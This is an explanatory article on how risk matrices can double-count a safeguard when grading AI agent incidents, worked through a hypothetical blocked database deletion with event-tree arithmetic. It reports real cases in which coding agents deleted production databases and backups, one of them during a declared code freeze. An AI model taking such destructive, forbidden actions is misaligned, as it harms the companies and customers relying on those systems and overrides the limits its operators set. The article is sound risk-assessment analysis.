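# Counting a safeguard twice, in severity and in likelihood, when grading AI agent incidents

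## What a risk matrix records when an agent's action is blocked

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a company's cloud account. Agents sometimes attempt harmful actions, so the organisations that run them set up safeguards. A safeguard is anything that prevents, stops or limits harm, and is also called a control, a barrier or a protection layer. People often grade the seriousness of a harmful attempt with a risk matrix, a grid with severity bands on one axis and likelihood bands on the other. Grading is fairly straightforward when the harm has happened, but harder when a safeguard stopped the action, because each axis could refer to either the small outcome that occurred or the large one that did not.

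### A blocked deletion

In a hypothetical incident, a coding agent has production credentials, which let it change the live systems a company's customers depend on. During a routine job, it issues a command that would delete a customer database. A permission check, which compares each command with a list of permitted actions, blocks it.

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The agent makes 20 such attempts a year. The check's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to block an attempt, is q = 0.05. The company loses $1,000,000 if the command runs and spends $100 of staff time if the check blocks it. In an average year, the check blocks 19 attempts and one results in a deletion. Using a single value of q is a simplification, because a real agent may respond to a refusal by trying a different command, which the check may be less likely to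 block.

In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the founder of PocketOS, a small software company, says a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and backups with one call to its cloud provider. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors AI incidents, also lists the case, and the AI-generated summary in its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding company Replit had wiped a live database during a "code and action freeze". The freeze was meant to prevent any change to production systems, so this safeguard failed when it was needed. We can't estimate how often agents try such commands from these two incidents, because a count of deletions leaves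 out the attempts that a check stopped.

### The two axes

Severity is how bad a stated outcome would be if it occurred, and likelihood is how often, or with what probability, the grader expects it to occur. Both ratings must refer to the same outcome. The US Federal Aviation Administration's risk management order (FAA, 2023) reflects this by defining likelihood as the chance of a hazard together with "an effect at a specific level of severity". One hazard can have many effects, and the agency asks for a severity rating for each.

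The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* states that, strictly, a matrix applies to accidents, because accidents have harmful outcomes, while a hazard has only the potential for harm. By that rule, a grader can't place "the agent tried to delete the database" on a matrix without adding an outcome, such as "the check blocked it" or "the database was lost."

Five bands on each axis are enough for the example.

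| Band | Severity: loss from the stated outcome | Likelihood: times a year the outcome occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 to under $1,000 | 0 to under 0.01 |
| 2 | $1,000 to under $10,000 | 0.01 to under 0.1 |
| 3 | $10,000 to under $100,000 | 0.1 to under 1 |
| 4 | $100,000 to under $1 million | 1 to under 10 |
| 5 | $1 million or more | 10 or more |

A value on a boundary belongs to the band that starts there, so a loss of $1,000,000 is severity 5 and one deletion a year is likelihood 4. Each band except those at the ends covers a factor of ten, which the UK Ministry of Defence describes as typical. Risk therefore varies by a factor of 100 inside a single cell, so a matrix can do little more than separate large risks from small ones. At severity 3 and likelihood 3, for example, the expected loss could be $1,000 a year (a $10,000 loss once in ten years) or close to $100,000 a year.

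The FAA's matrix numbers severity in the opposite direction, with 1 for catastrophic, and expresses likelihood per flight hour. A rate per year is cruder than a rate per hour of use, because if the company gives the agent twice as much work, the attempts per year may double with no change in how the agent behaves.

### What happened and what could have happened

The actual severity of an event is the harm it caused. For the blocked deletion, that is $100 of staff time, or band 1. The potential severity is the harm the event would credibly have caused if the blocking safeguard had failed, which is $1,000,000, or band 5.

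Workplace safety practice in Britain has long favoured using an event's potential severity to decide how thoroughly to investigate it. For example, under the Health and Safety Executive's *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook from the national regulator, employers should treat a scaffold collapse that hurts no one according to the major or fatal injuries it could have caused.

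Without a limit on what "could have" happened, every event would get the top grade. The usual limit is the worst credible outcome, which is the most serious outcome that could realistically follow in the circumstances. Bankruptcy from lawsuits over the deletion would count only if something about the company made it realistic. The FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2026), the safety manual for US air traffic control, counts an effect as credible if it is reasonable to expect it under the stated conditions within the assumed 30-year lifetime of a typical air traffic control system. That period does not suit AI agents well, because their models and permissions can change within months. The manual also has panels consider existing controls when they judge credibility, so a "worst credible" effect in air traffic control may already include some credit for a safeguard.

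A blocking safeguard, such as the permission check, stops a harmful action before it takes effect. A mitigating safeguard reduces the harm after an action has taken effect. A backup, for example, does not prevent a deletion but allows the data to be restored. PocketOS lost its backups in the same call that removed the database, so they could not limit the harm.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In health care, the Institute of Medicine's *Near-Miss Analysis* (2004) adds that the harm may be avoided through chance, prevention or mitigation. The blocked deletion is a near miss by prevention. If the check had been switched off and the command had failed only because the agent misspelled the database's name, the harm would have been avoided by chance. The potential severity would be the same, but there would be no safeguard to credit.

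The same chapter describes an older model in which an event is a near miss only if the official barriers failed and people recovered the situation informally. Under that model, a command blocked by a working permission check is not a near miss. The broader definition suits agents better, because a blocked command is still evidence that the agent issued it. The nearest term to "near miss" in AI policy is "hazard". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the OECD's definitions, under which an AI incident leads to harm and an AI hazard could plausibly lead to an incident.

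### Before and after safeguards

A grader who rates the risk before safeguards ignores the permission check, so all 20 attempts count as deletions and the grade is severity 5, likelihood 5. A grader who rates it after safeguards includes the check, which reduces deletions to 20 × 0.05 = 1 a year, and the grade is severity 5, likelihood 4. Severity stays the same because the check changes how often deletions happen, not how much harm each one does.

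The names for these grades are easy to confuse. *Inherent Risk*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the term as the risk in the absence of management action to alter its severity, which is close to a grade before safeguards. "Initial risk" sounds similar, but the FAA's definition includes the controls already in place when someone first assesses the hazard. The FAA uses "residual risk" for what remains after the selected controls are in operation. If two careful people fill in a box marked "initial risk", one could enter 20 deletions a year and the other could enter 1.

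### Forecasts and single events

One use of a risk matrix is to forecast a class of events, such as all the deletion attempts an agent will make next year. The likelihood axis then has a clear meaning, because each outcome in the class has an expected rate. The blocked attempt costs $100 and occurs 19 times a year, so it is graded severity 1, likelihood 5. The successful deletion costs $1,000,000 and occurs once a year, so it is graded severity 5, likelihood 4. Both grades are correct, and each gives the severity and likelihood of a single outcome.

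The other use is to grade one event that has already happened, such as a particular command that an agent issued. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends matrices for this as well, to show the significance of safety concerns that incidents reveal once a system is in service. But a past event has a probability of 1, so a grader who took the likelihood axis literally would put every past event in the top band. "Likelihood" has to mean something else, and forms do not always make clear what. Smith (2018), in *Event Risk Scoring*, an article for the risk management company DNV, describes two broad approaches.

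Under one reading, likelihood refers to recurrence. Smith points out that the identical event, with the same equipment, people and conditions, will never happen again, so recurrence really means "a similar event", and people struggle to agree on what counts as similar. For the blocked deletion, the rate is 20 a year if a similar event is any further attempt, but one a year if the attempt must also get past the check. Agents make the judgement harder because, after a change of model or tools, few later attempts may closely resemble last month's.

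The Health and Safety Executive's matrix grades an event by its worst potential consequence and its likelihood of recurrence, which runs from "rare" to "certain", where "certain" means that the event will happen again soon. Applied literally to the agent, the matrix takes severity from the deletion and likelihood from the attempt, which puts the incident in the top corner of the grid. This is a mismatched pair, a grade that takes its severity from one outcome and its likelihood from another. It overstates the expected loss because it leaves out the permission check. The grade is still defensible in the workbook, which is meant to help employers decide how deeply to investigate. An agent that keeps trying to delete databases deserves a thorough investigation however good the check is.

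The alternative is to score how close the event came to an accident. The grader imagines the event escalating, then considers which barriers remained and how likely they were to fail. Aviation organisations have turned this approach into event scores. For last Tuesday's command, the probability of failure is q, or 0.05, because the check was the only barrier between the command and the database. This is a probability per attempt, so it does not belong on an axis marked in times per year. A grader who enters it there will choose likelihood 2, but deletions at a rate of one a year belong in likelihood 4.

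Safety-critical industries have not agreed on what an event score should measure. Smith reports that DNV analysed 26 event-scoring methods from rail, aviation, oil and gas, nuclear power, health care and other industries. Some scored recurrence, some closeness to an accident, and some only the actual consequences. Smith concedes that re-imagining an event is subjective and that different people can score the same event differently. None of this work was about AI agents, and no one has tested whether people grading agent events would agree any better.

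Forecasts also draw on single events, but blocked attempts may differ from the ones that get through. The Institute of Medicine describes a study of medication errors in which modest overdoses were more likely to cause harm than massive ones, because staff were more likely to administer them. A permission check could likewise stop a blatant deletion command but pass a subtler one. A log of blocked commands would then poorly predict future deletions.

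A grader double counts a single effect of the check by lowering severity from the $1,000,000 deletion to the $100 block because the check worked, and then lowering likelihood from 20 attempts a year to one deletion a year because the check usually works. This pairs the severity of a block with the likelihood of a deletion, which on these figures understates the risk by several orders of magnitude.

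## How the same safeguard gets counted twice, with the arithmetic

The size of the understatement depends on which figures the grader pairs, and an event tree makes the pairing easy to check. An event tree is a diagram that branches on whether each safeguard works and gives each branch a probability and an outcome. Risk assessors in the nuclear and chemical industries use event trees widely, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Event Tree Analysis*.

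### The tree for the blocked deletion

The tree starts with the agent's 20 attempts a year and splits on whether the permission check blocks the command. The check blocks the command with probability 0.95, which gives 19 blocked attempts at $100 each, or $1,900 a year. The remaining probability of 0.05 gives one deletion a year, which costs $1,000,000. The expected loss is the sum, $1,001,900 a year.

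The UK Ministry of Defence's test for any such tree is that the frequencies of all outcomes must add up to the frequency of the starting event. Here they do, since 19 + 1 = 20.

*Event Tree Analysis (ETA)*, an appendix from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the general formula. The frequency of an outcome is the frequency of the starting event, f, multiplied by the probability that each barrier works or fails as it does in that path. With a single barrier that fails with probability q, the barrier blocks the event f × (1 − q) times a year and fails f × q times a year.

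*Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives an example in which simple multiplication overstates the accident rate. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a simplified risk calculation that chemical companies apply to one cause and one consequence at a time. In the example, a protection layer with q = 0.01 faces ten demands a year but is tested only once a year. Multiplication gives 0.1 accidents a year, while the layer's own failure rate gives 0.02. This correction suits equipment that breaks and stays broken until someone finds the fault. Plain multiplication is probably a better model for a permission check with a gap in its list, because the check fails on the missing command and may work on the next.

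### Crediting the check once

A grader can credit the check in likelihood, as in the grade after safeguards in the previous section. One $1,000,000 deletion a year gives an expected loss of $1,000,000 a year. This leaves out the $1,900 annual cost of blocks, an error of about 0.2%. A grader who wants to include that cost can grade the blocks on a separate line.

Several established methods work this way. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), a standard for measuring cyber risk, separates the frequency of attempts from "susceptibility", the probability that an attempt becomes a loss. For the agent, 20 attempts a year and a susceptibility of 0.05 give one loss event a year. The standard defines loss magnitude as the loss that results from a loss event, which excludes the $100 cost of a block. *Semiquantitative Risk Analysis* (Schwarz, Koerts and Hörcher,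 2019) reports on a working group of European chemical and energy companies and safety consultancies. In the procedure it sets out, the analyst first determines the severity of the final consequence, then uses the safeguards' failure probabilities to lower only the frequency.

*MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling threats to AI agent systems, takes the same approach. It accounts for existing security controls when estimating how likely an attack is to succeed, and only then combines likelihood with impact.

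Alternatively, the grader can credit the check in severity, by averaging the loss over all attempts:

0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $95 + $50,000 = $50,095

Likelihood then has to stay at 20 a year, because the average already includes the check's effect. The result is 20 × $50,095 = $1,001,900 a year, which matches the tree.

An average is an awkward measure of severity, though, because no attempt costs $50,095, and a company that could absorb twenty losses of that size in a year might not survive a single loss of $1,000,000. Some chemical companies nevertheless use severity bands that work in a similar way. Bridges and colleagues recall that several of LOPA's originators based their bands on the size and condition of a chemical release. Those bands already allowed for the chances that the release would ignite, that someone would be nearby and that the person would die, so an analyst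 who used them needed to estimate only how often the release would occur.

A grader can also apply the credit to the risk as a whole, rather than to severity or likelihood. *Belief at Risk* (2026), which proposes a risk measure for AI agents, multiplies the agent's risk before controls by one minus the controls' effectiveness. In its example, a human approval step cuts unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, so the remaining risk is 0.2 of the original.

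### The averaged form of the error

Suppose the grader multiplies the average severity, $50,095, by the rate of deletions, one a year. Both figures include the check's 5% failure probability, so the recorded loss of $50,095 a year is 20 times too low.

To see where the 20 comes from, let b be the loss from a blocked attempt and L the loss from one that gets through. The average loss per attempt is

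A = (1 − q) × b + q × L

The true expected loss is f × A a year, but the grader has recorded f × q × A. The true figure is therefore 1/q = 1/0.05 = 20 times the recorded one. Because A cancels, this factor does not depend on the size of the loss from a block or a deletion.

Process safety engineers know this error well. AIChE's *When AND When NOT to Use Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* warns that if a company already allows for a probability, such as the chance of ignition, when it chooses a severity category, entering that probability again in the calculation "would be double-counting these factors". Bridges and colleagues add that some analysts do this to "cook" the numbers after the calculated frequency comes out above the company's limit. They write from long experience as consultants but give no count of how often this happens. Their examples concern ignition and the presence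 of people, not a blocking safeguard, but the algebra is the same.

The factor 1/q grows as the safeguard improves. If a check misses half of all attempts, counting it twice understates the risk by a factor of 2. If it misses one attempt in a thousand, the factor is 1,000. The approval step in *Belief at Risk* leaves a fifth of the incidents, so crediting it twice would understate the risk by a factor of 5.

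*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for AI agents, designed partly to prevent this double counting. The formula multiplies the factors that make harm more frequent or more severe, then divides the result by K, which is the probability of catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them. Severity means the final consequence of a failure, and anything that makes an attack harder or recovery faster belongs only in K. For the permission check, K is 1/0.05 = 20, so 20 attempts a year × $1,000,000 ÷ 20 gives the correct $1,000,000 a year. Dividing by K twice gives $50,000, which is the incorrect figure from averaging minus the $95 that blocked attempts add to the average.

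Karim and colleagues obtained a K of about 1.5 in their simulation of a warehouse robot. Counting those controls twice would understate the risk by only a third, an error much smaller than most other uncertainties in such a model.

A safeguard can also be counted twice within likelihood alone. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) separates threat likelihood, impact, active controls and residual exposure, which it describes as "often collapsed incorrectly". It also allows users to update the likelihood from incident records, which can already reflect the controls. If the company's incident log lists only completed deletions, it shows one a year. Someone who mistakes that for the rate of attempts and multiplies it by 0.05 will forecast one deletion every 20 years. This forecast counts the check twice and is again too low by a factor of 1/q.

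### Several safeguards

The factor for the averaged form extends easily to several blocking safeguards in a row. An action gets through only if all of them fail. If they fail independently, the probability of that is the product of their failure probabilities:

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

For several safeguards, replacing q in the derivation with Q, the probability that they all fail, gives an understatement by a factor of 1/Q. If the safeguards fail independently, Q is q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, so the factor is (1/q₁) × (1/q₂) × … × (1/qₙ). If they tend to fail together, Q is larger than the product of the individual probabilities and has to be estimated jointly.

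Suppose the company adds a human reviewer who misses one harmful command in ten, and that a block by either safeguard costs $100. Then Q = 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the company expects one deletion every ten years. The average loss per attempt is $5,099.50, and the true expected loss is $101,990 a year. A grader who multiplies that average by 0.1 deletions a year records about $510, or 1/200 of the true figure. Adding the reviewer cut the true risk to about a tenth of its earlier value and the recorded risk to about a hundredth.

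Only safeguards credited in both severity and likelihood contribute to the understatement. For example, a grader might average severity over the reviewer's decisions alone, which gives 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,090 for each command that passes the check. The matching likelihood is one such command a year. This entry is sound because it credits the check only in likelihood and the reviewer only in severity. If the grader also lowers the likelihood to 0.1 a year because of the reviewer, the entry understates the risk by a factor of 10.

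### The mismatched pair

In the mismatched pair, the grader records the $100 cost of the block as the severity and the expected rate of deletions, one a year, as the likelihood. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $100 a year. The true figure is $1,001,900, which is 10,019 times as large.

In the same notation as before, the true loss is f × [(1 − q) × b + q × L] and the recorded loss is f × q × b. Dividing one by the other gives

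L/b + (1 − q)/q

In the example, this is 10,000 + 19. The 10,000 comes from giving a deletion the severity of a block. The 19 comes from leaving out the blocked attempts, of which there are 19 for every deletion.

When a block causes little loss and the harm it prevents is large, L/b dominates the factor, and the quality of the safeguard hardly affects it. Adding the human reviewer raises the factor only from 10,019 to 10,199. The error depends mostly on how much worse the avoided outcome was than the actual one, so it is largest for the most dangerous actions. If the grader enters a loss of zero because nothing happened, the recorded risk is zero whatever the agent tried to do.

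The entry "$100, once a year" pairs the cost of a block with the frequency of a deletion. The company expects 19 blocks a year at $100 each and one deletion at $1,000,000, so no branch of the tree has a $100 loss once a year. The entry also fails the adding-up test. If the grader puts it in place of the blocked branch, the outcomes add up to 2 a year instead of 20, leaving 18 attempts unaccounted for.

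A plainly worded question on a form can prompt graders to enter a severity and likelihood that match. The likelihood table in *Model matrix* (2026), a template from Britain's National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA), includes the question "What is the likelihood of the consequence occurring?" A grader who has entered $100 as the consequence and answers literally will write 19 times a year. That grades the blocks correctly but leaves the deletion ungraded, so the form still needs a second line for the deletion.

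### The four grades in the matrix

The five-band matrix from the previous section gives the four entries these grades. The last column is the product of the two band numbers, which many organisations use as a single score.

| Entry | Severity | Likelihood | Implied loss a year | Grade (severity, likelihood) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: check credited in likelihood | $1,000,000 | 1 a year | $1,000,000 | (5, 4) | 20 |
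| Correct: check credited in severity | $50,095 | 20 a year | $1,001,900 | (3, 5) | 15 |
| Averaged error | $50,095 | 1 a year | $50,095 | (3, 4) | 12 |
| Mismatched pair | $100 | 1 a year | $100 | (1, 4) | 4 |

The two correct entries describe almost the same expected loss, but they score 20 and 15. Neither counts the safeguard twice. The gap is a fault of the matrix and has two causes.

One is rounding. A loss of $50,095 is about five times the lower edge of severity band 3, and a rate of 20 a year is twice the lower edge of likelihood band 5. The matrix discards both factors, which multiply to about 10, the width of one band.

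The other is multiplying the band numbers. Each band covers a factor of ten, so band numbers behave like logarithms, and adding them corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. The UK Ministry of Defence reproduces a matrix from the International Maritime Organization that adds the two scores for this reason. With addition, the four entries become 9, 8, 7 and 5. The correct entries then differ by one because of rounding, while with multiplication they differ by five.

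Multiplied scores also make the errors look smaller than they are. With scores of 20 and 12, the averaged error appears to hide less than half the risk, but it hides 95%. With scores of 20 and 4, the error looks like a factor of 5, but the real factor is about 10,000. Scores can even rank the smaller of two risks higher, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) shows with a pair of fuel leaks.

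A reviewer can't detect double counting from the grade alone. The averaged error scores 12, which is 3 away from the correct 15, while the two correct scores, 15 and 20, are 5 apart. And (3, 4) can be a correct grade. Suppose the company keeps a tested backup that reduces the cost of a deletion to $50,000. The backup then lowers severity to 3 and the check lowers likelihood to 4, so each safeguard is counted once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, similarly distinguishes prevention controls, which make failures less frequent, from recovery controls, which limit their impact. To tell a correct (3, 4) from the averaged error, the reviewer has to know why the grader chose severity 3.

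### When the error changes a decision

A wrong grade matters most when it moves a risk into a different priority band. The NPSA template treats scores of 15 to 25 as extreme, 8 to 12 as high, 4 to 6 as moderate and 1 to 3 as low, and organisations use these bands to decide who manages a risk and how urgently. Both correct entries for the deletion fall in the extreme band. The averaged error moves the risk down to high, and the mismatched pair moves it down to moderate.

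Small changes to the example can hide the averaged error. If a deletion cost $5,000,000, the average loss per attempt would be $250,095, which is severity 4. The erroneous grade would be (4, 4), scoring 16, and the correct grade (5, 4), scoring 20. Both are extreme, although the error still understates the loss by a factor of 20. The risk also stays in the extreme band if the agent instead makes 200 attempts a year and ten get through. The correct grade then scores 25 and the erroneous one 15, while the recorded loss falls from about $10 million a year to about $500,000. Whether the averaged error changes the priority depends partly on where the figures fall within their bands.

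The mismatched pair is more likely to change a risk's priority. A $100 block is always severity 1, so the score can't exceed 5, and no risk graded this way can rank above moderate. On the NPSA bands, the priority stays the same only if the risk was low to begin with or the harmful outcome was itself in severity band 1.

Other matrices set different boundaries between risk levels. Schwarz and colleagues built a composite from their companies' matrices, with five severity rows that describe injuries and deaths and four risk levels from A (very large and unacceptable) to D (acceptable). As a rough illustration, those rows can stand in for the five severity bands used here. The correct entry that counts the check in likelihood is then rated A, which calls for a change of process or design. The other correct entry and the averaged error are both rated B, which is still unacceptable but calls only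 for risk reduction. The mismatched pair is rated C, which a company may tolerate once it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The averaged error therefore can't be distinguished from a correct grade, and the mismatched pair makes an unacceptable risk look tolerable.

Even when the priority band stays the same, the error can mislead anyone who reuses the figures. Suppose the human reviewer would cost $200,000 a year. The tree gives a saving of $1,001,900 − $101,990 = $899,910 a year, about 4.5 times the cost. The averaged error gives a saving of about $49,600 and the mismatched pair gives $90, so a company relying on either figure would decide against having the reviewer.

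The error also distorts comparisons between risks. Suppose the same agent also over-orders cloud computing once a year, at a cost of $80,000, with no safeguard. That risk is correctly graded (3, 4), the same cell where the averaged error puts the deletion. The company would treat the two as equally serious, although the expected loss from deletions is more than 12 times as large.

Double counting matters even when the inputs are rough, because it always lowers the grade, whereas ordinary uncertainty can raise or lower it. Bridges and colleagues put the usual uncertainty in any single factor of a LOPA calculation at ten times in either direction, and estimates for AI agents are unlikely to be better. In the example, double counting lowers the result by a factor of 20 with one safeguard and 200 with two.

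Stricter limits can't reliably compensate either. Schwarz and colleagues found that strict limits and lenient calculation rules often offset each other in company matrices, so different companies reached similar results. This works when the leniency is roughly constant, but the averaged error varies with q. A limit tightened enough to correct for a check that misses one attempt in 20 would still be 50 times too lax for a check that misses one in 1,000.

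## Why risk matrices invite the error

A risk matrix has an axis for severity and an axis for likelihood, but usually no place to record which outcome the two ratings describe. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, traces the design to a definition of risk that Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981. They described each risk with a scenario s, its probability p and its outcome y, and gave all three the same index:

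{sᵢ, pᵢ, yᵢ}

If we use yearly rates instead of probabilities, the blocked deletion has two triples of scenario (s), rate (p) and consequence (y), one for deletions that are blocked and one for a deletion that is completed. A risk matrix records p and y but omits s, so a reader can't tell from the cell whether both values came from the same triple.

Wall's own complaint is that matrices leave out the decision maker's preferences. In his earthquake example, the same cost forecast can be a significant or an insignificant risk, depending on the cost at which the decision maker starts to see a loss. This omission matters when a company decides how much to spend on a risk, but it doesn't lead anyone to count a safeguard twice.

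### Which outcome to grade

The criticism of risk matrices that best explains double counting is that their inputs are ambiguous. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argues that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that different users may give the same risk opposite ratings. The consequences of a deletion attempt are uncertain until the check has worked or failed. A grader could defend a severity of $100 (band 1), $50,095 (band 3) or $1,000,000 (band 5).

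The UK Ministry of Defence lists the same difficulty as a disadvantage of matrices. Its example is a fire, which can cause anything from no harm to multiple deaths, so graders struggle to decide which combination of likelihood and consequence to use. When a form asks for the two ratings separately, graders can easily rate the consequence of one outcome and the likelihood of another.

Treating small probabilities as zero may make this error more likely. Wall reports research in which people did so for probabilities between 0 and about 0.05. The permission check's failure probability is 0.05, so a grader might assume the check always works and rate the severity of only the $100 block. If the same grader then correctly worked out the likelihood of a deletion, the rating would combine the severity of the block with the likelihood of the deletion. No one has tested whether graders do this.

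### Faults that remain when the ratings match

Cox's other main criticisms apply even when severity and likelihood describe the same outcome. One is that a typical matrix has poor resolution and can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Pickering and Cowley (2010), in *Risk matrices*, calculate this fraction for a 25-cell matrix as 3/25 × 17/25 = 0.082. The two factors appear to be the shares of high-risk and low-risk cells. If so, the product covers only pairs in which the first hazard drawn is the high one. Allowing either order doubles it to about 16%, so the matrix would still fail to separate most pairs.

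Wide bands help to hide double counting, though they don't cause it. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2013), as summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, describes a matrix whose top band starts at $20 million. That matrix would treat a $20 million loss like one of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo oil well blowout cost BP.

Cox's most serious charge concerns risks whose frequency falls as their severity rises. For these, he found, a matrix can lead to decisions that are worse than random. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out his example, which has two bands on each axis and a set of risks that follow a simple rule:

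frequency = z − severity

Suppose severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, the high band on each scale starts at 0.5, and a risk's frequency is always 0.75 minus its severity. A risk with a severity of 0.1 then has a frequency of 0.65. It counts as medium because its frequency is in the high band, but the product of its severity and frequency is only 0.065. A risk with a severity of 0.375 also has a frequency of 0.375. It counts as low because neither number is in the high band, but its product is about 0.141. Under these assumptions, every medium risk has a smaller product than every low risk.

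Vatanpour and colleagues tested the concern on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, mostly using estimates of how common each was among Canadian blood donors between 1987 and 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the matrix still placed the larger risks in the higher category. It ranked smaller risks above a larger one only after the researchers added four artificial risks, generated from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these medium, though they were smaller than the risk from TT virus, a common, mild infection that it rated low. The researchers concluded that Cox was right in theory but that the problem had limited practical scope in their data.

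They also point out that negative correlation between severity and likelihood should be common, because risk management makes severe outcomes rarer, as a permission check does with an agent's deletion attempts. Cox's reversals are a separate fault from double counting, since they can occur even when every severity and likelihood pair matches. The blocked deletion happens not to be reversed, since the deletion scores 20 and the blocks score 5, which is the right order.

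Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also criticize risk matrices because their rankings depend on arbitrary design choices. They searched OnePetro, a database of oil and gas papers, and found 527 results for risk matrices. They removed 120 papers published before 2000 and, from the rest, kept the 68 that both promoted matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. Dropping papers that repeated the same example left 30. The sample covers what advocates of matrices in one industry publish, which may differ from what companies do.

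In 25 of the 30 papers, a higher score meant a worse risk, and in the other five a lower score did. This choice can change how risks rank. On the five-band matrix used for the deletion, a $1,000,000 loss once in 200 years is (5, 1) and scores 5, while a $20,000 loss once in 20 years is (3, 2) and scores 6, so the smaller loss ranks first. If the company reverses both scales so that 1 is the worst band, the pairs become (1, 5) and (3, 4), with scores of 5 and 12. The lower score is now the worse one, so the $1,000,000 loss ranks first. This ranking is correct, because the larger loss has an expected cost of $5,000 a year and the smaller one $1,000.

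Thomas and colleagues also found that small changes to the width of the bands could reorder the risks. Like the choice of direction, this affects what happens to a pair of ratings after someone has chosen them, so it doesn't explain double counting. None of the 30 papers they surveyed gave enough figures to calculate how far its matrix distorted the underlying risks, and a reviewer looking for double counting would face the same obstacle.

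### The likelihood of the event or of the consequence

Risk professionals disagree about what the likelihood axis refers to, which matters directly for double counting. HB 436 is a 2013 handbook from the Australian and New Zealand standards bodies on applying ISO 31000, the international risk management standard. It defines likelihood as the overall likelihood of experiencing particular consequences, not only the likelihood of the event that leads to them.

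In Paladin Risk's *The Risk Management Standard Strikes again*, an Australian practitioner quotes this rule and rejects it. He objects that one event can affect safety, compliance, revenue and reputation, so the rule calls for a separate likelihood for each, with no obvious way to combine them into one rating. He makes a similar point about the handbook's example of a well-worded risk, in which shoplifting reduces the margin on sales by more than 5%. A shop that followed the example might also need entries for reductions of less than 2.5%, 2.5% to 5%, and so on.

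He prefers an older method, in which the grader rates the likelihood of the event, finds its most plausible consequence in each area, and pairs the likelihood with the most serious of these. His example is food poisoning at a kiosk in an aquatic centre. Stronger controls at the kiosk make food poisoning less likely, and he rates it as unlikely. The most plausible consequences are minor for safety and revenue and insignificant for compliance and reputation, so the overall consequence is minor. The risk is probably low, and he expects it to stay low as long as the controls remain effective.

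The controls enter the likelihood rating. They can also enter the consequence rating, because which consequence seems plausible depends on what the grader assumes about the controls. Suppose the kiosk has a refrigerator alarm. Without it, the kiosk would serve spoiled food ten times a year, each time putting several customers in hospital. The alarm catches nine cases in ten, so the grader lowers the likelihood from ten a year to one. The grader then reasons that the alarm would catch any badly spoiled food, so the most plausible consequence is a mild stomach upset. This counts the alarm twice, because in the one remaining case a year the alarm has failed and several customers still go to hospital.

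A limit on batch size could properly lower the severity because fewer people would eat the spoiled food after the alarm failed, just as a backup lowers the severity of a deleted database. Paladin Risk doesn't list the kiosk's controls, so the minor rating could rest on either kind. For shoplifting, the practitioner recommends using the effectiveness of the controls to determine both likelihood and consequence, but doesn't warn about using the same effect on both axes.

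For the agent, the result of his method depends on how the grader names the event.

| Method | Event or outcome graded | Severity | Likelihood | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 436 | The check fails and the database is lost | $1,000,000 | 1 a year | (5, 4) |
| HB 436 | The check blocks the command | $100 | 19 a year | (1, 5) |
| Paladin Risk | The agent deletes the database | $1,000,000 | 1 a year | (5, 4) |
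| Paladin Risk | The agent attempts a deletion, with the check left out of likelihood | $100 | 20 a year | (1, 5) |
| Paladin Risk | The agent attempts a deletion, with the check included in likelihood | $100 | 1 a year | (1, 4) |

The method gives the right answer if the event is a completed deletion. If the event is an attempt, the most plausible consequence is a block, since 95% of attempts are blocked. A grader who then follows the advice to lower the likelihood when controls are stronger gets the mismatched pair in the last row. Permission checks don't make attempts rarer, but that advice doesn't distinguish attempts from completed harm.

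Paladin Risk is right that HB 436's rule makes more work. With four impact areas and five levels of consequence, someone applying the rule literally could have to estimate 20 likelihoods for one kiosk. But an agent's action with a single blocking safeguard has only two main outcomes. A company that wants one rating can rate both outcomes and use the higher rating, so the handbook's rule seems the better choice here.

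### Official wording and the pressure to score low

Some official guidance also leaves room for the error. In the New Zealand Government's *Find the final risk ratings*, a team starts from its initial ratings, lists the existing controls and decides whether they reduce the risk's impact, its likelihood or both. Each of the page's three examples lowers only one rating. In one, a highly effective control cuts the likelihood to "possible" and moves the risk from zone 3 to zone 2.

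Lowering both severity and likelihood is sometimes correct, as when a control prevents some of the harm and limits the rest. The guidance has no test for telling this case from double counting. A team grading a blocked deletion could agree that the check kept the impact down to $100 and that it makes deletions rare. The team would then move the risk from (5, 5) to (1, 4), lowering the score from 25 to 4, when the correct grade is (5, 4).

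Graders may also have a reason to prefer the lower score. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the layout of the matrix may, consciously or not, choose estimates that make a risk look smaller so that it attracts less scrutiny from management. Pickering and Cowley describe a similar practice they call reverse engineering, where people adjust likelihood or consequence to reach the score they want. Double counting is an easy way to do this, because a real safeguard supports each reduction and each looks reasonable when reviewed separately.

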